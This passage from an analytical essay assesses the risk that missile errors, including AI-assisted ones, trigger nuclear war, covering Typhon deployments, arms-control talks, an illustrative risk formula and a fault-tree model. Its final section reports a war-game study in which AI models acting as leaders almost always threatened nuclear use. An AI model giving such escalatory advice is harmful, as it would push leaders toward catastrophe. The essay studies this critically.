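The United States and its allies argue that conventional missiles make war less likely. Koizumi said storing Typhon at Kadena would show how quickly American forces can move it, and his ministry says it will strengthen deterrence (Jiji Press's *U.S. Military to Store Typhon Missile Launcher in Okinawa*). A Wall Street Journal report, relayed by the Russian state outlet Vesti, describes a NATO defence plan that relies on precise long-range weapons to hit bases, depots and factories inside Russia and does not include nuclear escalation.

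This argument deserves weight in any estimate of technical error, because most targeting errors occur when armed forces are striking many targets. A deployment that prevents a war also prevents the errors the war would have produced. Conventional missiles also give a government under attack an alternative to surrendering or using nuclear weapons. But nobody can measure how many wars the missiles prevent, and the NATO plan has its own risk. According to Vesti, NATO's supreme commander in Europe wants to be able to strike everything that "supports, enables or controls" the Russian army. Some headquarters that control conventional units may also control nuclear ones.

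The allied case also depends on people remaining in command, and no public evidence suggests that software decides when Typhon fires. In Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield*, the policy analyst Giorgos Verdi says that AI sifts through more intelligence than people could analyse, and humans then interpret the results and act. The strike on Minab showed that this arrangement has limits.

The US Army is also looking for a successor called the Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher. Liang reports that the Army wants four prototypes of a heavy version for medium-range cruise missiles. "Autonomous" seems to mean mainly that the vehicle can move without a driver, not that software decides to fire. That distinction might be less reassuring to an adversary who sees such a launcher move.

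### Talks on limits

Russia and the United States were not negotiating limits on these missiles in September 2026. In Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026), Zakharova said conditions for serious strategic talks do not exist and that deploying missiles in Europe would "nullify the prerequisites" for them. She also called the American wish to include China unrealistic, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Speaks*.

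European governments were more open to talks with Russia by November. Their diplomats told the Financial Times that they were ready to discuss limits on missile deployments and older arrangements for preventing conflict (Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026)). These included the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory. The report appeared during talks in Abu Dhabi on ending the war in Ukraine, and European governments insisted that the war be settled first, according to UNN's *Europe is ready to discuss with Russia the revival of Cold War-era* (2026). Nobody had announced a schedule for missile talks, and it was unclear whether Russia would take part.

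A limit on launchers would be easier to verify than a limit on AI, because inspectors can count launchers but can't easily check what software a missile unit uses. The Mk 70 launcher is harder to count, though, because it looks like a 40-foot shipping container. Putin's 2020 proposal included mutual inspections of Kaliningrad and of American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland.

Governments can also tell each other about launches in advance, which is the subject of *Mitigating Miscalculation* by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues. Such notices prevent alarms over tests and space launches if they reach the radar crews. They can't cover an accidental launch, so a government also needs a hotline and the willingness to admit a mistake within minutes. India took two days to admit its accidental BrahMos launch.

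### Four numbers in a chain

The steps from an error to a nuclear response form a product:

yearly risk = *E* × *u* × *a* × *r*

*E* is the number of serious missile errors a year, and *u* is the share that nobody catches before launch. Of the errors that get through, *a* is the share that the adversary reads as a nuclear attack or an attack on its nuclear forces, and *r* is the share of those that it answers with nuclear weapons. The first two numbers correspond to *n* × *p* and 1 − *c* in the earlier formula. These values for them are invented:

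| Arrangement | Errors a year (*E*) | Share not caught (*u*) | Uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 |
| With AI, equally good checking | 0.05 | 1% | 0.0005 |
| With AI, weaker checking | 0.05 | 3% | 0.0015 |

In the last row, AI halves the number of errors, but uncaught errors still rise by half, from one every 1,000 years to one about every 670 years. With half as many errors, uncaught errors become more frequent than before if more than 2 percent of errors go uncaught. If *a* and *r* stay the same, the yearly risk of a nuclear response also rises by half, however small it was.

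AI might lower *a* as well. An adversary with better tracking software could tell sooner that a missile is alone and heading away from the adversary's nuclear bases. If this cut *a* by a third, it would cancel the increase in the last row. But *a* and *r* depend heavily on where the missiles are, what they can carry and how bad relations are. The missile's owner can't improve either one by fixing the missile's software.

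Multiplying yearly averages can underestimate the risk that an adversary mistakes a missile error for an attack, because the error rate and the chance of misreading tend to rise together in a crisis. Suppose crises take up 2 percent of the time. In calm periods, uncaught errors occur at a rate of 0.001 a year, and the adversary reads 1 percent of them as an attack. In a crisis, the rate rises to 0.01 a year because everyone is hurrying, and the adversary reads half of them as an attack. Crises then account for about 91 percent of the misread errors, and multiplying the yearly averages would underestimate the total by a factor of almost five.

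### The fault-tree model

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled such a chain in more detail in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. In their model, the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack by the other and starts a war by launching what it believes is a counterattack.

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a method from engineering. The analyst puts the disaster at the top of a diagram and works down through the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events. If any one of several events is enough, the analyst can add their probabilities as an approximation, provided they are small. The researchers treated false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at some average rate. They used public information to estimate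 how often crises and false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to launch in response.

They used the model to compare remedies. GCRI, the research institute where they worked, reports that two options reduced the modelled risk. One was to make it easier to tell a real submarine-launched attack from a false alarm, and the other was to lower the forces' alert level part of the time. The institute cautions that anyone considering these options would first have to check their effect on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war.

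The main criticism is that the inputs are partly guesses. In their *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that few public data exist on how often alarms led to each level of American conference or to the Soviet and Russian equivalents. The probability that a leader would launch is even harder to estimate. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, or about 2.7 a year. If each carried a one-in-a-million chance of a launch, a mistaken war would occur about once in 375,000 years, compared with once in 3,750 years if the chance were one in 10,000. Four conferences without a launch are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth, since they are statistically compatible with any chance up to about 50 percent.

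The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same faulty chip apparently caused both NORAD alarms of June 1980, three days apart. The model covers false alarms, so it would need a separate branch for a real missile launched by mistake.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has long argued for this kind of analysis, writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that applying it to nuclear deterrence poses significant challenges. He still recommends detailed models for finding ways to reduce the risk, but prefers a simpler method for a first estimate of its size (Hellman 2020). This seems sensible, because a comparison of two remedies can still be right when a badly wrong input affects both equally, but an estimate of absolute probability would be wrong. In a later report for RAND, Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing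 the risk.

### Chatbots in a nuclear war game

AI could also influence *r* by advising a leader how to respond. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a preprint from King's College London, Kenneth Payne had leading AI models make the decisions in simulated nuclear crises. According to Desmarais, the models almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The result is a reason not to let a chatbot advise a president in a crisis, but it provides little evidence about technical error in a missile system. Payne studied the choices models made when acting as leaders, not how often software misreads a radar track, selects the wrong building or launches a missile without an order. A threat is also different from a launch, and a model in a game loses nothing if its threat fails. Applying the finding to a real crisis would require knowing how often leaders ask for such advice and how often they follow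 it.
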